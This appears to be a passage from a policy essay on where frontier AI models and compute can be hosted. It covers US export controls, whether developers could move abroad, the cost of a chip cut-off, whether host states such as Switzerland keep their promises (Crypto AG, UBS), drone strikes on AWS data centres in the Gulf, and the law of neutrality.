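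The government has a better argument that export controls cover some of the model's answers. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that controlled technology includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but banning all foreign use would require proof that Anthropic's filters could not block them. Rozenshtein thinks the model's weights fit the regulations best because they are the technology itself. He finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

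On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for its evidence and asked whether it had followed the consultation process in the 2018 law (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

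The legal case against the order looks strong for ordinary users but weak for anyone with access to the weights. This made little difference to customers in June, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and negotiated instead of suing. One customer, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June after 11 days without the model. A hospital or ministry that depended on Fable could also have lost service, even with an excellent legal argument.

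The November rule controls chip sales according to how the data centre will use the chips. This avoids the dispute over access, because the bureau doesn't need to claim that renting out compute is itself an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the older position on cloud services still applies, but much more narrowly.

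### What a server in Zurich would have changed

The June order applied to users according to their nationality, and to Anthropic because it is an American company. It also covered sending the models out of the United States. It did not depend on where users' requests were processed. If Anthropic had served the Brazilian health ministry from Zurich, the ministry's staff would still have been foreign nationals, and the people who could switch the model off would still have worked for a company in San Francisco.

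A foreign server might even have helped the government's legal case. Anthropic can argue that answering a Brazilian's question from a server in Virginia exports nothing. It would have much more trouble making that argument about copying its model weights to Zurich, because the copy leaves the country. No general rule currently requires a licence to export model weights, but the department could impose that requirement on a single company by sending another letter.

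Moving the server helps only if nobody who has to obey the American government can switch the model off. The ministry would need its own copy of the weights, running on chips owned by the ministry or a local operator. Anthropic doesn't give customers the weights of its models, but developers of open-weight models release theirs, and the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. If the ministry had run Rio's open model in a Swiss-owned data centre, the June order would not have affected it. Open-weight models are usually somewhat weaker than the best American ones, though.

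### Could an American developer leave?

Anders Woodruff's essay for Redwood Research explains how the US president could block Anthropic if it tried to escape these controls by no longer being an American company. To be independent, a developer would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property abroad, and the government has ways to stop nearly all of these transfers.

Export regulations are enough to stop a company from moving its chips abroad. Shipping them to the company's own building in another country is still an export, even without a sale. Smuggling would not work either, because smugglers move a few thousand chips at a time and a frontier developer would need to move millions.

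The president can block the money for a move abroad under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Once he declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, he can freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. A developer can hardly avoid such transactions if it moves abroad, because it has to rent buildings, open bank accounts and pay suppliers there. The president can use these powers without a vote in Congress, whereas nationalising the developer would probably require one. Woodruff therefore thinks it is much easier for a president to keep a developer in the country than to take it over.

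The legal basis for using emergency powers in this way has weaknesses. A court had recently ruled against President Trump's use of emergency powers to impose tariffs, though Woodruff replies that tariffs are taxes, while blocking a transaction is a restriction. A more serious obstacle, identified in the Harvard Law Review essay, is that the emergency powers law forbids controls on "informational materials", and a model is arguably one. The president's power under this law to freeze a departing company's bank accounts therefore looks safer than his power to stop it from moving its model weights abroad.

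A developer could abandon its American assets and start again with what it had abroad. Woodruff thinks it would lose its place at the frontier unless it was already far ahead. It would lose most of its compute, and every large international bank would avoid it to protect their American business. Chip makers would also have reason to refuse it, because the US government could threaten their access to American equipment and software.

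Woodruff is less certain that the government would have the political will to stop a departure, though he expects both parties, national security officials and most of the public to support doing so. One objection is that the administration has let companies sell large numbers of AI chips to the Gulf and some even to China. Woodruff answers that those sales make money for American companies and that the government can stop them later, while a developer that has left is difficult to bring back. The June order supports his view, because officials willing to shut down a popular model within three days of its release, over a bypass whose seriousness was disputed, would probably also try to stop its developer from leaving.

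Individual researchers can still leave. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in Paris, and Woodruff accepts that the government probably can't stop people from leaving with their own savings. But researchers who leave can't legally take the weights, and they would have to raise money and buy chips like any other start-up.

A company could also register in Europe and keep renting American data centres, but the US government would still have its main leverage over it. Leicht predicted in early 2026 that if Anthropic moved abroad, the government could control its remote access to American compute. The government has since restricted remote access to a model and, for Chinese customers, to chips abroad, so his prediction now looks more plausible.

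Leicht's own argument is less about law than about compute and investors. He describes a frontier developer as a thin wrapper around its compute, and Europe will remain short of compute for some time. The most ambitious European project, a 1 GW supercomputer in France, had only a preliminary agreement when he wrote, and the EU's planned gigafactories would not operate before 2028. He also argues that Anthropic wanted to be the first big AI company to sell shares to the public. Moving would mean reassuring investors again and perhaps settling for a London listing in late 2027, after OpenAI had raised money in New York. This second argument is weaker because it applies only until a company has listed.

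### Growing abroad by degrees

Leicht advises allied governments that want to host a share of American developers' compute to ask developers what they need and offer it. Governments could sign contracts to use the models in public administration and national security, steer pension and sovereign wealth funds into AI, and speed up permits. He also wants them to match American copyright rules, because otherwise developers would run models abroad but keep training them at home.

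Woodruff expects a backlash against even a gradual move, citing the Biden administration's requirement, no longer in force, that companies keep at least half their compute in the United States. But American companies are already expanding abroad with little opposition. Microsoft is renting capacity in Norway and OpenAI is to use the campus in Abu Dhabi, both with chips that the American government could have withheld. Gradual growth seems feasible as long as Washington sees it as American business expanding, which is why Leicht advises the allies to present the plan as buying American.

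This gives a developer only limited independence. The foreign sites depend on regular deliveries of new chips, which the government can stop as soon as the developer seems to be leaving the country rather than expanding abroad. Grimm's plan for American-owned inference sites in Europe has the same weakness.

The host countries may gain more. Leicht compares compute to oil and argues that if a group of countries could take 10% of the world's inference capacity offline, prices would jump everywhere and other governments would have to take the group seriously. This comparison is too generous, because a data centre needs new chips to stay important, whereas an oil field stays important for decades.

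### What a cut-off costs

Suppose the United States stops all deliveries of new chips to a neutral host but can't interfere with the ones already there. The host's cluster keeps running at the same size while frontier compute grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, the cluster's size relative to the frontier is 1/*g*^*t* of what it was when deliveries stopped.

Epoch AI recently found that the capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. That is 12/9 doublings a year, so *g* is currently 2^(12/9), or about 2.5. If additions keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate.

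The table also includes a cautious case in which compute grows only as fast as spending. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the largest cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $725 billion in 2026 and cite a projection of more than $1 trillion for 2027, about 1.4 times as much. Applying that growth rate to compute assumes that chips stop delivering more computing power per dollar.

| Years without new chips | Relative size left if *g* is about 2.5 | Relative size left if *g* is about 1.4 |
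|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 73% |
| 2 | 16% | 53% |
| 3 | 6% | 38% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 28% |

At the measured rate, total compute doubles four times in three years, which reduces the cluster to a sixteenth of its former relative size. If training runs grew as fast as total compute, a 500 MW neutral site that now needs just over 13 months to complete a leading developer's three-month training run would need more than 17 years for the equivalent run three years later.

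Broken chips matter much less. If 5% of the cluster failed every year and nobody could replace it, the site would have 5.4% of its relative size left after three years, compared with 6.3% if nothing failed. Stockpiling spare parts would therefore do almost nothing to keep the site competitive, although it would keep the machines running.

A cut-off harms a guest less if the guest only runs a finished model. The Brazilian ministry's system would still sort patient records as quickly as before. The ministry would notice the cut-off when its workload grew, or when it wanted a newer model that needed more computing than the site could spare.

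Countries that want to use compute as leverage have much less time. If Leicht's coalition held 10% of the world's inference capacity and the United States stopped its supply, the coalition's share would fall to about 4% after a year and 1.6% after two, so it would have to use its threat within months.

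## Whether a host government keeps its promise under pressure

Once a Swiss operator's chips are running in Zurich, the US government can do little more than stop new ones from arriving. The Swiss government, however, can send people into the building. A treaty like Luxembourg's forbids that, but a guest still has to judge whether the host would honour it in a crisis, when breaking it might bring a large gain or avert a large loss.

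### What a host can do to a data centre

Police can search a data centre with a warrant. In a military emergency the host can go further. Swiss law, for example, lets the army requisition private property during active service, in return for compensation. Taxes work more slowly but are hard to escape, since the owner can't move a $25 billion site. A government can target a foreign AI company without naming it by taxing heavy users of electricity.

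The host may cut the power for reasons unrelated to the guest. In December 2021 Iceland's state power company reduced supplies to some industrial customers, including data centres, because its reservoirs were low. A year later the Swiss government drafted rules for rationing electricity among large consumers in case of a winter shortage. The host can also order telecoms companies to disconnect the site, so that the machines keep running but the guest can't access them remotely.

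Parliament can repeal the law that protects the guest. The guest would notice a repeal, a power cut or a tax bill, but it might never find out if the host's intelligence service secretly gave another state access to the servers.

### Before and after the investment

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies, the economist Raymond Vernon described how a foreign company loses bargaining power once it has invested in a country. Before a mining company digs a mine, it can choose between countries, so governments offer it low taxes and generous terms. Once it has spent the money, it can't move the mine, and the government can demand more. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original terms go out of date as the host government gains power.

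Stephen Kobrin tested the idea outside mining in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987), using data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Relative bargaining power explained the terms companies got. But manufacturers didn't inevitably lose power over time, as mining companies tended to, because a factory often depends on its parent company for new technology, while a mine keeps producing ore after its foreign owners leave.

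An AI data centre has something of both, because the building and the grid connection can't move, but the chips soon become outdated and need replacing. A guest that installs its chips in yearly batches therefore keeps more bargaining power than one that installs them all at the start. That bargaining power doesn't protect the model weights, since a host that wants them only has to copy them once.

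### When a promise enforces itself

A host with no conscience and no fear of courts might still keep its promise because hosting pays. Let *B* be the yearly benefit it gets from all its guests, through taxes, wages and electricity sales, and let *r* be its discount rate, which measures how much less it values money that arrives a year later. If the guests stay for ever, the benefits are worth *B*/(1+*r*) + *B*/(1+*r*)² + …, which adds up to *B*/*r*. If the host breaks its promise, it makes a one-off gain, *G*, and the guests leave for good. The promise enforces itself only while

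*G* < *B*/*r*.

If *B* is $500 million and *r* is 10%, the future benefits are worth $5 billion. In the table, the host could gain $2 billion by taking over part of a large site or copying what runs there. All the figures are illustrative.

| Situation | Gain from breaking the promise | Loss from breaking it | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | $2 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
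| A foreign government threatens sanctions that would cost the host $4 billion | $6 billion | $5 billion | No |
| The host's government counts only the next four years of benefits | $2 billion | $1.6 billion | No |
| The breach is secret and guests discover it after 26 years | $2 billion | $0.4 billion | No |

The sanction counts towards *G* because the host avoids it by breaking the promise. A threat worth more than $5 billion would be enough to make breaking the promise worthwhile, even if the host wanted nothing from the data centre. Great powers can easily make threats that large. In August 2025 the United States put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, then agreed in November to cut it to 15%. Switzerland sells the United States goods worth roughly $60 billion a year, so losing 1% of those sales would cost its exporters $600 million a year in revenue. The loss of income would be smaller, but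 the comparison with a *B* of $500 million is still discouraging.

Even without a threat, the condition is hard to meet if the site is big enough. A host that could put a fifth of a $25 billion site to its own use would gain as much as it lost. At the other extreme, Estonia pays Luxembourg at most €300,000 a year, worth €3 million at the same discount rate. That rent can't be why Luxembourg keeps its word, so its alliance with Estonia and its wider reputation must be worth far more to it.

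The formula leaves out honesty, law and domestic politics, and it assumes that every guest leaves after the host breaks its promise. Swiss history gives some idea of how much those omissions matter.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a company near Zug, sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, many of which trusted it because it was Swiss. American and German intelligence agencies secretly bought the company in 1970, and it sold many customers machines with encryption weak enough for the owners to break. The Germans left the partnership at the end of 1993. Journalists exposed the operation in February 2020, and the parliamentary committee that oversees the Swiss intelligence services (GPDel) opened an inquiry within days.

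The GPDel's inquiry questioned 32 current and former members of the federal government and administration. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak encryption machines. The service let the exports continue and collected technical details and customer lists so that it could read the messages too. It later did this with American consent.

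The service also misled the Swiss police, who investigated Crypto AG in 1994 and 1995 after one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, had spent nine months in an Iranian prison and begun to talk about the company. The service told the police that it had no sign of foreign intelligence behind the firm, and they dropped the case without establishing who owned the company. No defence minister before Viola Amherd, who took office in 2019, learned of the operation. In 2017 the head of the service refused to accept clear evidence about the company in writing.

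A host's ministers could therefore sign a treaty in good faith and believe they were keeping it while their own intelligence service helped another state read the guest's data. The delay before exposure also weakens the deterrent. Journalists broke the story 26 years after the Swiss service found out, the same interval as in the last row of the table. A host that discounts the future at 10% a year would treat a $5 billion loss 26 years away as equivalent to losing about $420 million today.

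The GPDel held the Swiss authorities jointly responsible for Crypto AG's activities, but it didn't find the cooperation illegal. Swiss law still allows the intelligence service and a foreign partner to use a Swiss company together to gather information about other countries. In such an operation, the foreign service's work no longer counts as the crime of espionage against a foreign state. The committee wanted ministers to weigh the political consequences first and didn't ask for a ban. Switzerland can be militarily neutral and still take sides in intelligence matters. The committee observed that the law doesn't require equal treatment of foreign states in this area, since the government decides which countries to spy on and which services to work with.

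Philippe Bauer, a member of the committee, told Swissinfo that the eavesdropping had served the country, notably when Libya held Swiss hostages. An AI model that answered a foreign ministry's questions would reveal much more than the ministry's telegrams did. A guest with a treaty would at least have a legal claim if it discovered the spying, which Crypto AG's customers did not. It could also employ people able to check the equipment, as the Swiss authorities did with their own Crypto AG machines. According to the GPDel, those machines were never weak, although a different company sold the federal administration insecure ones.

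The scandal's aftermath also hurt foreign customers, because the Swiss government suspended the export licences of Crypto AG's successor companies, which delayed deliveries to friendly states. The GPDel found no legal justification for suspending the general licences and thought the government had probably acted in bad faith when it postponed individual applications indefinitely.

### Bank secrecy

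A Swiss law of 1934 made it a crime for bankers to reveal their customers' affairs. It protected a large industry, and Swiss governments defended it for decades. They gave way when the United States threatened the country's biggest bank.

American investigators had found that UBS helped Americans hide money from the tax authorities, and the Justice Department was ready to prosecute. A criminal conviction might have destroyed the bank, whose balance sheet was more than three times the size of the Swiss economy. On 18 February 2009 the Swiss financial regulator ordered UBS to hand over the files of about 250 customers, and the Americans received them the same day, while some of the customers were still fighting disclosure in court. In January 2010 the Federal Administrative Court ruled the order unlawful. The Federal Supreme Court reversed that ruling in July 2011, accepting that the regulator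 could act to avert serious harm to the economy.

The US tax authorities also wanted information on up to 52,000 accounts. In August 2009 the Swiss government agreed to process requests for 4,450 of them. The Administrative Court found that the agreement went beyond the existing tax treaty, so the two governments gave it treaty status, and the Swiss parliament approved it in June 2010. The court had delayed disclosure but could not prevent it once the government and parliament had changed the law.

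Wegelin, a Swiss private bank founded in 1741, thought it was safer because it had no branch in the United States, and it took on some of the customers who were leaving UBS. American prosecutors indicted it anyway and seized money it kept at a bank in Connecticut. Wegelin pleaded guilty in January 2013 and closed. A Swiss data-centre operator with no American offices would still need dollars, banks and suppliers, which could expose it to American pressure too.

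In 2018, nine years after the UBS order, Switzerland began exchanging bank information automatically. It sent foreign tax authorities details of around 2 million accounts, and those authorities no longer had to name a suspect.

Switzerland lost less than the formula would predict. It was still the world's largest centre for cross-border private wealth in 2024, because many customers had other reasons to bank there and rival countries were also giving up secrecy. If guests are unlikely to leave after a breach, *B*/*r* overstates the deterrent. But the bank customers were private individuals who had no treaty with Switzerland, and many were evading tax. A government guest with a treaty would have a much stronger claim, which Swiss ministers would find more embarrassing to ignore.

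### Four days in February 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Swiss government at first declined to adopt the EU's sanctions and only tightened its rules against evading them. On 28 February, under pressure from its neighbours, the United States and many of its own citizens, it adopted the sanctions. By the end of the year it had frozen Russian assets worth about CHF7.5 billion and followed the EU in banning the sale of IT services to the Russian government and Russian companies.

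Swiss law allows the government to join sanctions imposed by Switzerland's main trading partners. The government maintained that doing so was compatible with neutrality, which forbids military support for a side at war. But in August 2022 the Russian government refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral.

Under these rules, a Russian ministry renting AI computing in Zurich could have lost access without any Swiss official considering it a breach of neutrality. The Swiss government took four days to change its policy, while Luxembourg has promised Estonia 24 months' notice. A treaty with a long notice period and no exception for sanctions would make it harder to cut off a guest so quickly, though a host that relies on the EU for much of its trade might be unwilling to sign one. For a guest considering Switzerland, the possibility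 of EU sanctions matters more than the possibility that Switzerland would join a war.

### Surveillance law and the companies that objected

In early 2025 the Swiss government proposed new surveillance duties for communications companies. According to Le News' *Proton freezes Swiss investment over surveillance fears* (2025), the rules would make encrypted messaging providers identify their users, store their data and give it to the authorities on request. Supporters argued that online fraud and child exploitation thrive on anonymity. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor had moved his email to Proton, a Geneva company. Andy Yen, who runs Proton, said the rules would make its Swiss services less private than Google's.

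Proton, which built its business on Swiss privacy, froze its Swiss investments and decided to put its AI data centres, a CHF100 million project, in Germany and Norway. TechRadar's *Is Proton leaving Switzerland?* reported that the company would move most of its physical infrastructure out of Switzerland, beginning with its AI assistant Lumo. Proton chose two NATO members for its most sensitive servers because it preferred their data laws.

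The draft would also oblige providers to decrypt messages if they hold the keys. According to the Internet Society's *Positive Development in Swiss Surveillance (VÜPF and VD-ÜPF) Framework Debate*, the government confirmed that this would not apply to end-to-end encryption, in which only the users hold keys. That exemption would help AI companies less than messaging companies, because a model normally has to process a user's question in unencrypted form to answer it.

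Other Swiss companies disagreed about how to respond. NymVPN, which sells private internet connections, also threatened to leave, according to TechRadar's *We would be less confidential than Google*. TechRadar's *A war against online anonymity* reported that the cloud company Infomaniak planned to stay and comply, but Infomaniak later clarified that it opposed the draft in its current form, according to TechRadar's *Cloud service Infomaniak steps up fight with Proton* (2025). Samuel Bendahan, a Socialist member of parliament, shared Proton's worries about surveillance but objected to a company using money to pressure a democracy.

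The government then slowed down. Bodoky (2026), in *VÜPF revision*, reported that the justice department had ordered an outside assessment of the plan's effects and was preparing a second consultation. Proton had said that it might still invest CHF900 million in Geneva if the rules stayed favourable, so the government had a visible *B* to consider. It is hard to know how much this influenced the government, since political parties and cantons had also objected. The dispute was still going on in September 2026, when Jon Fanzun of Swico, the Swiss technology industry association, argued against the revision in ICTjournal's *OSCPT* (2026).

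A public consultation gives companies time to object or leave, which UBS's customers did not have in 2009. But some changes attract less attention because they remove a barrier for foreign authorities. Article 271 of the Swiss criminal code forbids people in Switzerland to carry out official acts for a foreign state without permission. This is one of the main reasons a Swiss operator can't simply give a customer's files to a foreign prosecutor. On 28 October 2026 the government began offering companies special permits to give customer files to EU prosecutors, according to Steiger's *Schweizer Tech-Unternehmen dürfen Kundendaten direkt an EU-Strafverfolgungsbehörden herausgeben* (2026).

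The EU's e-evidence rules can compel technology companies that serve customers in the EU to hand over data directly, even if the data are in Switzerland. Without a Swiss government permit under Article 271, companies such as Swisscom and Proton would have had to break either EU or Swiss law, and the industry had asked for a solution. Each permit lasts up to two years and covers only requests from a competent EU authority. In 2013, the government gave Swiss banks individual permits under the same article to cooperate with American prosecutors, after parliament had rejected a law that would have let them do so.

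A foreign ministry that rents from a Swiss cloud company should therefore ask whether the company also serves the EU and has one of these permits. If so, an EU prosecutor may be able to obtain the ministry's files without a Swiss judge first examining the request.

### Hosts that held out

Switzerland has also resisted strong pressure. In 1983 an American grand jury was investigating the oil trader Marc Rich for tax evasion and wanted documents from his company in Zug. A judge in New York fined the company $50,000 a day for withholding them. When the company prepared to send the documents, the Swiss authorities seized them and told the Americans to ask through official channels. The seizure protected the documents, but the fines continued until the company settled in October 1984, by which time they came to about $21 million.

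In 2022 and 2023 the Swiss government refused to let Germany send Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition to Ukraine, despite loud criticism from its neighbours. Swiss industry lost some business as a result, since a German manufacturer began making the ammunition in Germany.

Iceland, which belongs to NATO and has no army, stood up to the United States over WikiLeaks, which had published secret American documents. When FBI agents arrived in 2011 to investigate the organisation, the interior minister refused to cooperate and asked them to leave. After a payment company stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, Iceland's Supreme Court ordered the company in 2013 to resume or pay a daily fine.

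In these cases the governments applying the pressure had fairly limited interests at stake, and none threatened anything comparable to the collapse of UBS. The hosts behaved roughly as the formula predicts. This is encouraging for a guest that stores patient records, but less so for a developer whose model a great power considers essential to its security.

Courts can restrain a host's intelligence service, but slowly. Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court found that the intelligence service's monitoring of radio and cable traffic violates fundamental rights and gave the government five years to fix it, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will Gerichtsurteil zur Kabelaufklärung rasch umsetzen* (2025). Meanwhile, the government wants to extend the service's powers to monitor communications and enter computer systems, according to Galaxus' *Intelligence Service Act*. The lower house backed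 wider powers by 111 votes to 40 in June 2026, according to Privacy Guides Community's *Switzerland's Lower House votes to expand Federal Intelligence Service powers* (2026).

Foreign partners can make it more damaging for a host government to break a promise. The EU lets personal data flow freely to Switzerland because it considers Swiss data protection adequate. Civil-society groups warned in a letter, published by Statewatch as *Swiss government urged to rethink mass telecoms surveillance plan*, that wider surveillance could endanger this status. Losing it would hurt Swiss companies that have nothing to do with AI hosting, so the government has a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on *B*.

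If a treaty lets a tribunal make the host pay damages *D* for a breach, the condition becomes *G* < *B*/*r* + *D*. Governments have long used bilateral investment treaties for this purpose in mining and oil. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, by Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, explains why a country might agree to be bound in this way. If a few poor countries sign such treaties, investors prefer those countries and the other poor countries have to sign too, which may leave all the hosts worse off. Guests would benefit from the same competition between data-centre hosts, but probably only if several countries had enough electricity and land.

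Collecting damages can be hard. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, and a decade later Russia had paid nothing. Switzerland would be much more likely to pay, but a guest could also ask it to leave a deposit with a bank in a third country. The bank would release the money if a tribunal found a breach. Lowering *G* may work better, because a host gains little by seizing disks it can't read or chips that won't run without the guest's keys.

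### Leverage over the guest's country

A host can gain leverage over the guest's country without breaking any promise, simply because it could seize or shut down the data centre. Brookings compares this danger with American dependence on Taiwan's chip factories. It considers AI data centres unlikely to become as concentrated, but suggests the United States might still have to make new commitments to defend them.

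The host's leverage depends largely on how much it would cost the guest to leave. A year's delay might cost the owner of a 500 MW American data centre about $2.7 billion, scaling up from Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's estimate. If a replacement took two years to build, the owner would lose some $5.4 billion, so it would do better to give in to any demand that cost less than that than to move. The host would lose $5 billion in future benefits if the guest left, using the illustrative *B* and *r* from earlier. With losses so similar, neither side could be confident of winning a confrontation.

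The American government also has ways to retaliate, such as refusing licences for new chips. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so a single 500 MW site in a neutral country would give the host little influence over the American government. The 5 GW campus planned in Abu Dhabi is ten times as large and could give the Emirati government considerably more. Brookings adds that the danger depends on who operates the site, what it runs and how closely the host's aims match those of the United States.

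Brazil would be in a weaker position if its health ministry ran its only working model in Zurich. Swiss negotiators in an unrelated trade dispute would know that a shutdown could stop Brazilian hospitals from sorting patient records. They might never mention it, but Brazilian negotiators would have to allow for a shutdown. The ministry could remove most of this leverage by keeping a second model ready to run in Brazil, even a smaller and less capable one.

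## Armed attack and the law of neutrality

A host state that keeps all its promises may still be unable to stop another country from bombing a guest's data centre. The Iranian drone attacks of March 2026 on Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the UAE and Bahrain were apparently the first air strikes on a large cloud company's data centres. Both countries host American forces, so the strikes are not clear evidence of whether neutrality protects a data centre, but they show how much damage one cheap weapon can do to a cloud region.

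### The strikes on Amazon

The war began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The next day Shahed 136 drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Another drone landed close to an AWS site in Bahrain. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a log of AWS's notices, dates the first problems there to early 2 March.

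AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, which are supposed to back each other up. A second log, IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), shows how this backup failed in the UAE. When the first zone lost power, AWS's main storage service kept working normally because it was designed to survive the loss of one zone. After a second zone failed, customers had great difficulty storing or retrieving data, and nobody could start a new server anywhere in the region. The Bahrain region lost one zone at first.

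The strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Three large Emirati banks and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem had outages. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, adds that data-residency rules barred some public bodies, banks and hospitals from moving their data to a working region abroad. A digital embassy is one way for a government to avoid this problem.

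AWS first expected repairs to take at least a day. On 30 April it said neither region could support customers' applications, and it expected several more months of disruption, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). On 15 September it gave up on recovering anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had by then resumed work in other regions from backups or surviving copies. AWS was replacing the equipment but gave no completion date.

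Some of the damage in Bahrain probably came from later attacks. AWS reported one affected zone there in March, but by September the damage covered several zones and exceeded what its services could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). At the start of April, Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at a company's site after an Iranian attack, without naming the company (Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*). Iran's Revolutionary Guard then said it had destroyed Amazon's centre in retaliation for assassinations of Iranians (China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain*, 2026).

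A ceasefire in June lasted about three weeks. In July the Guard said it had destroyed the Bahrain site again, this time with cruise missiles, in response to American strikes on an unfinished nuclear plant. it-daily's *Iran Reports “Destruction” of AWS Data Center in Bahrain* found no independent confirmation at the time. The AWS region had been out of service since the spring, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026), so a hit would have made little difference to customers.

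Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, quotes the Fars news agency as saying that Iran struck Bahrain in March "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. It is hard to see how a drone strike could reveal that role. Iran may also have had a broader aim. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes the attacks as a way to hurt America's Gulf partners and use up their air defences.

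### How neutral were the hosts?

Hague Convention V of 1907, the main treaty on neutrality in land warfare, makes neutral territory inviolable. Belligerents may not fight there or move troops or supplies across it. In return, the neutral state must stop both sides from using its territory for their operations. It may use force to resist an attack without losing its neutral status. The Gulf states never joined the convention, but Kudrin (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran War*, notes that many scholars consider the law of neutrality binding on all states as customary law.

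The UAE said it would not let anyone use its territory, airspace or waters for attacks on Iran. But it hosts Al Dhafra Air Base, an important American site, and Bahrain hosts the US Fifth Fleet. In *Gulf States and Iran*, Redaelli and Bultrini (2026) argue that such host states could become formally neutral only by closing the bases and interning the troops, which none of them was going to do.

Scholars disagree about whether the Gulf states became parties to the conflict with Iran. TRENDS, a think tank in Abu Dhabi, describes the UAE in *Between Norm and Protection* as a non-belligerent that tried to stay out. Lottaz argues in *Gulf Limbo* that the Gulf monarchies became co-belligerents by hosting bases for strikes on Iran, much as Panama did when it leased land to the American military in the Second World War. For Redaelli and Bultrini, a host state's status depends on what it allows or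 does.

| What the host does | Its status | What Iran may lawfully do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the bases and interns the troops | Neutral | Nothing by force |
| Lets the bases support the war, but not launch attacks | Non-belligerent | Protest, claim reparation, take peaceful countermeasures |
| Lets the United States launch attacks from the bases | Probably still non-belligerent, but responsible for aggression | Use limited force against those bases |
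| Joins the attacks with its own forces | Party to the war | Use force against military targets |

The table applies only if the American and Israeli campaign was unlawful, as Redaelli and Bultrini assume, because otherwise Iran would have no right of self-defence. They also think that strikes on infrastructure other than the bases need a separate and much stronger justification, so even in a host state in the third row, commercial data centres would not automatically be lawful targets.

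Switzerland hosts no foreign military bases and, if a war broke out, would have a far better claim to neutrality than either Gulf state. It could still weaken that claim by what it allows in its data centres.

### A radio station or a telephone cable

Articles 3 and 8 of Hague Convention V have different implications for AI. Article 3 forbids a belligerent to set up a radio station, or other equipment for communicating with its forces, on neutral territory. It also forbids a belligerent to use such equipment if it built it there before the war for purely military purposes and never opened it to public messages. Article 5 requires the neutral state to prevent both. Under Article 8, however, a neutral state need not stop belligerents from using telegraph and telephone cables or radio equipment that belongs to the state, to companies or to private individuals.

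Suppose the United States and China are at war, and the American military analyses drone footage on an AI cluster in Zurich. If only the military uses the cluster, the comparison with the radio station is persuasive, because the cluster is closed to the public and its work is entirely military. It also contributes more to the fighting than a radio station, which only passes on orders, because it may help choose the target. Kudrin draws on work by Jeremy Davis, who reads the neutral's duty of non-participation as covering logistics services and resupply points as well as weapons.

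The argument for treating a commercial cloud like a cable is that any paying customer can use it and a private company owns it. Article 7 also lets companies in a neutral country sell arms to belligerents, so it would be strange to bar them from selling computing. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential restatement by international lawyers of the law on cyber operations, broadly supports this view for communications. It concludes that a belligerent may use a public network such as the internet for military purposes even if parts of the network are on neutral soil.

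But the manual also says that a neutral may not knowingly let belligerents conduct hostile operations from computer infrastructure on its territory. An army's email can therefore pass through Zurich, but a cyberattack should not start there. Analysing footage falls between these cases, and neither the manual nor the 1907 convention addresses it directly. The best guide is probably who can use the cluster and what they do with it. A reserved cluster used to pick targets closely resembles the station in Article 3, even if a private operator owns the building. A general cloud that stores an army's payroll among other data resembles the cable.

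Article 9 requires a neutral that restricts belligerents' use of its cables to restrict both sides equally and to make private owners do the same. American export rules already require permission before a data centre in Zurich sells large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, but not to American ones. If Article 9 covers compute as well as cables, then in a war between the United States and China, Switzerland might have to stop its operators from serving the American military too, or stop them from following the American export rules.

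Digital embassies raise a different problem, because the host promises not to enter the premises. If the guest state goes to war and starts running military AI there, a neutral host has a duty to stop it but has given up the power to inspect. Estonia's backup of its pension register does not raise this problem. A digital-embassy treaty that covers AI should prohibit military use during a war and give the host, or an inspector both governments trust, a way to check compliance.

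A neutral state that fails to stop a serious violation of its neutrality may lose some of its protection. Kudrin quotes a manual on air and missile warfare that lets the other belligerent use the force necessary to end the violation if it has no feasible and timely alternative. The UN Charter sets stricter limits on force, but lawyers disagree about how much of this older right of self-help survives, so a host would be unwise to assume it has lapsed.

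### When a data centre is a lawful target

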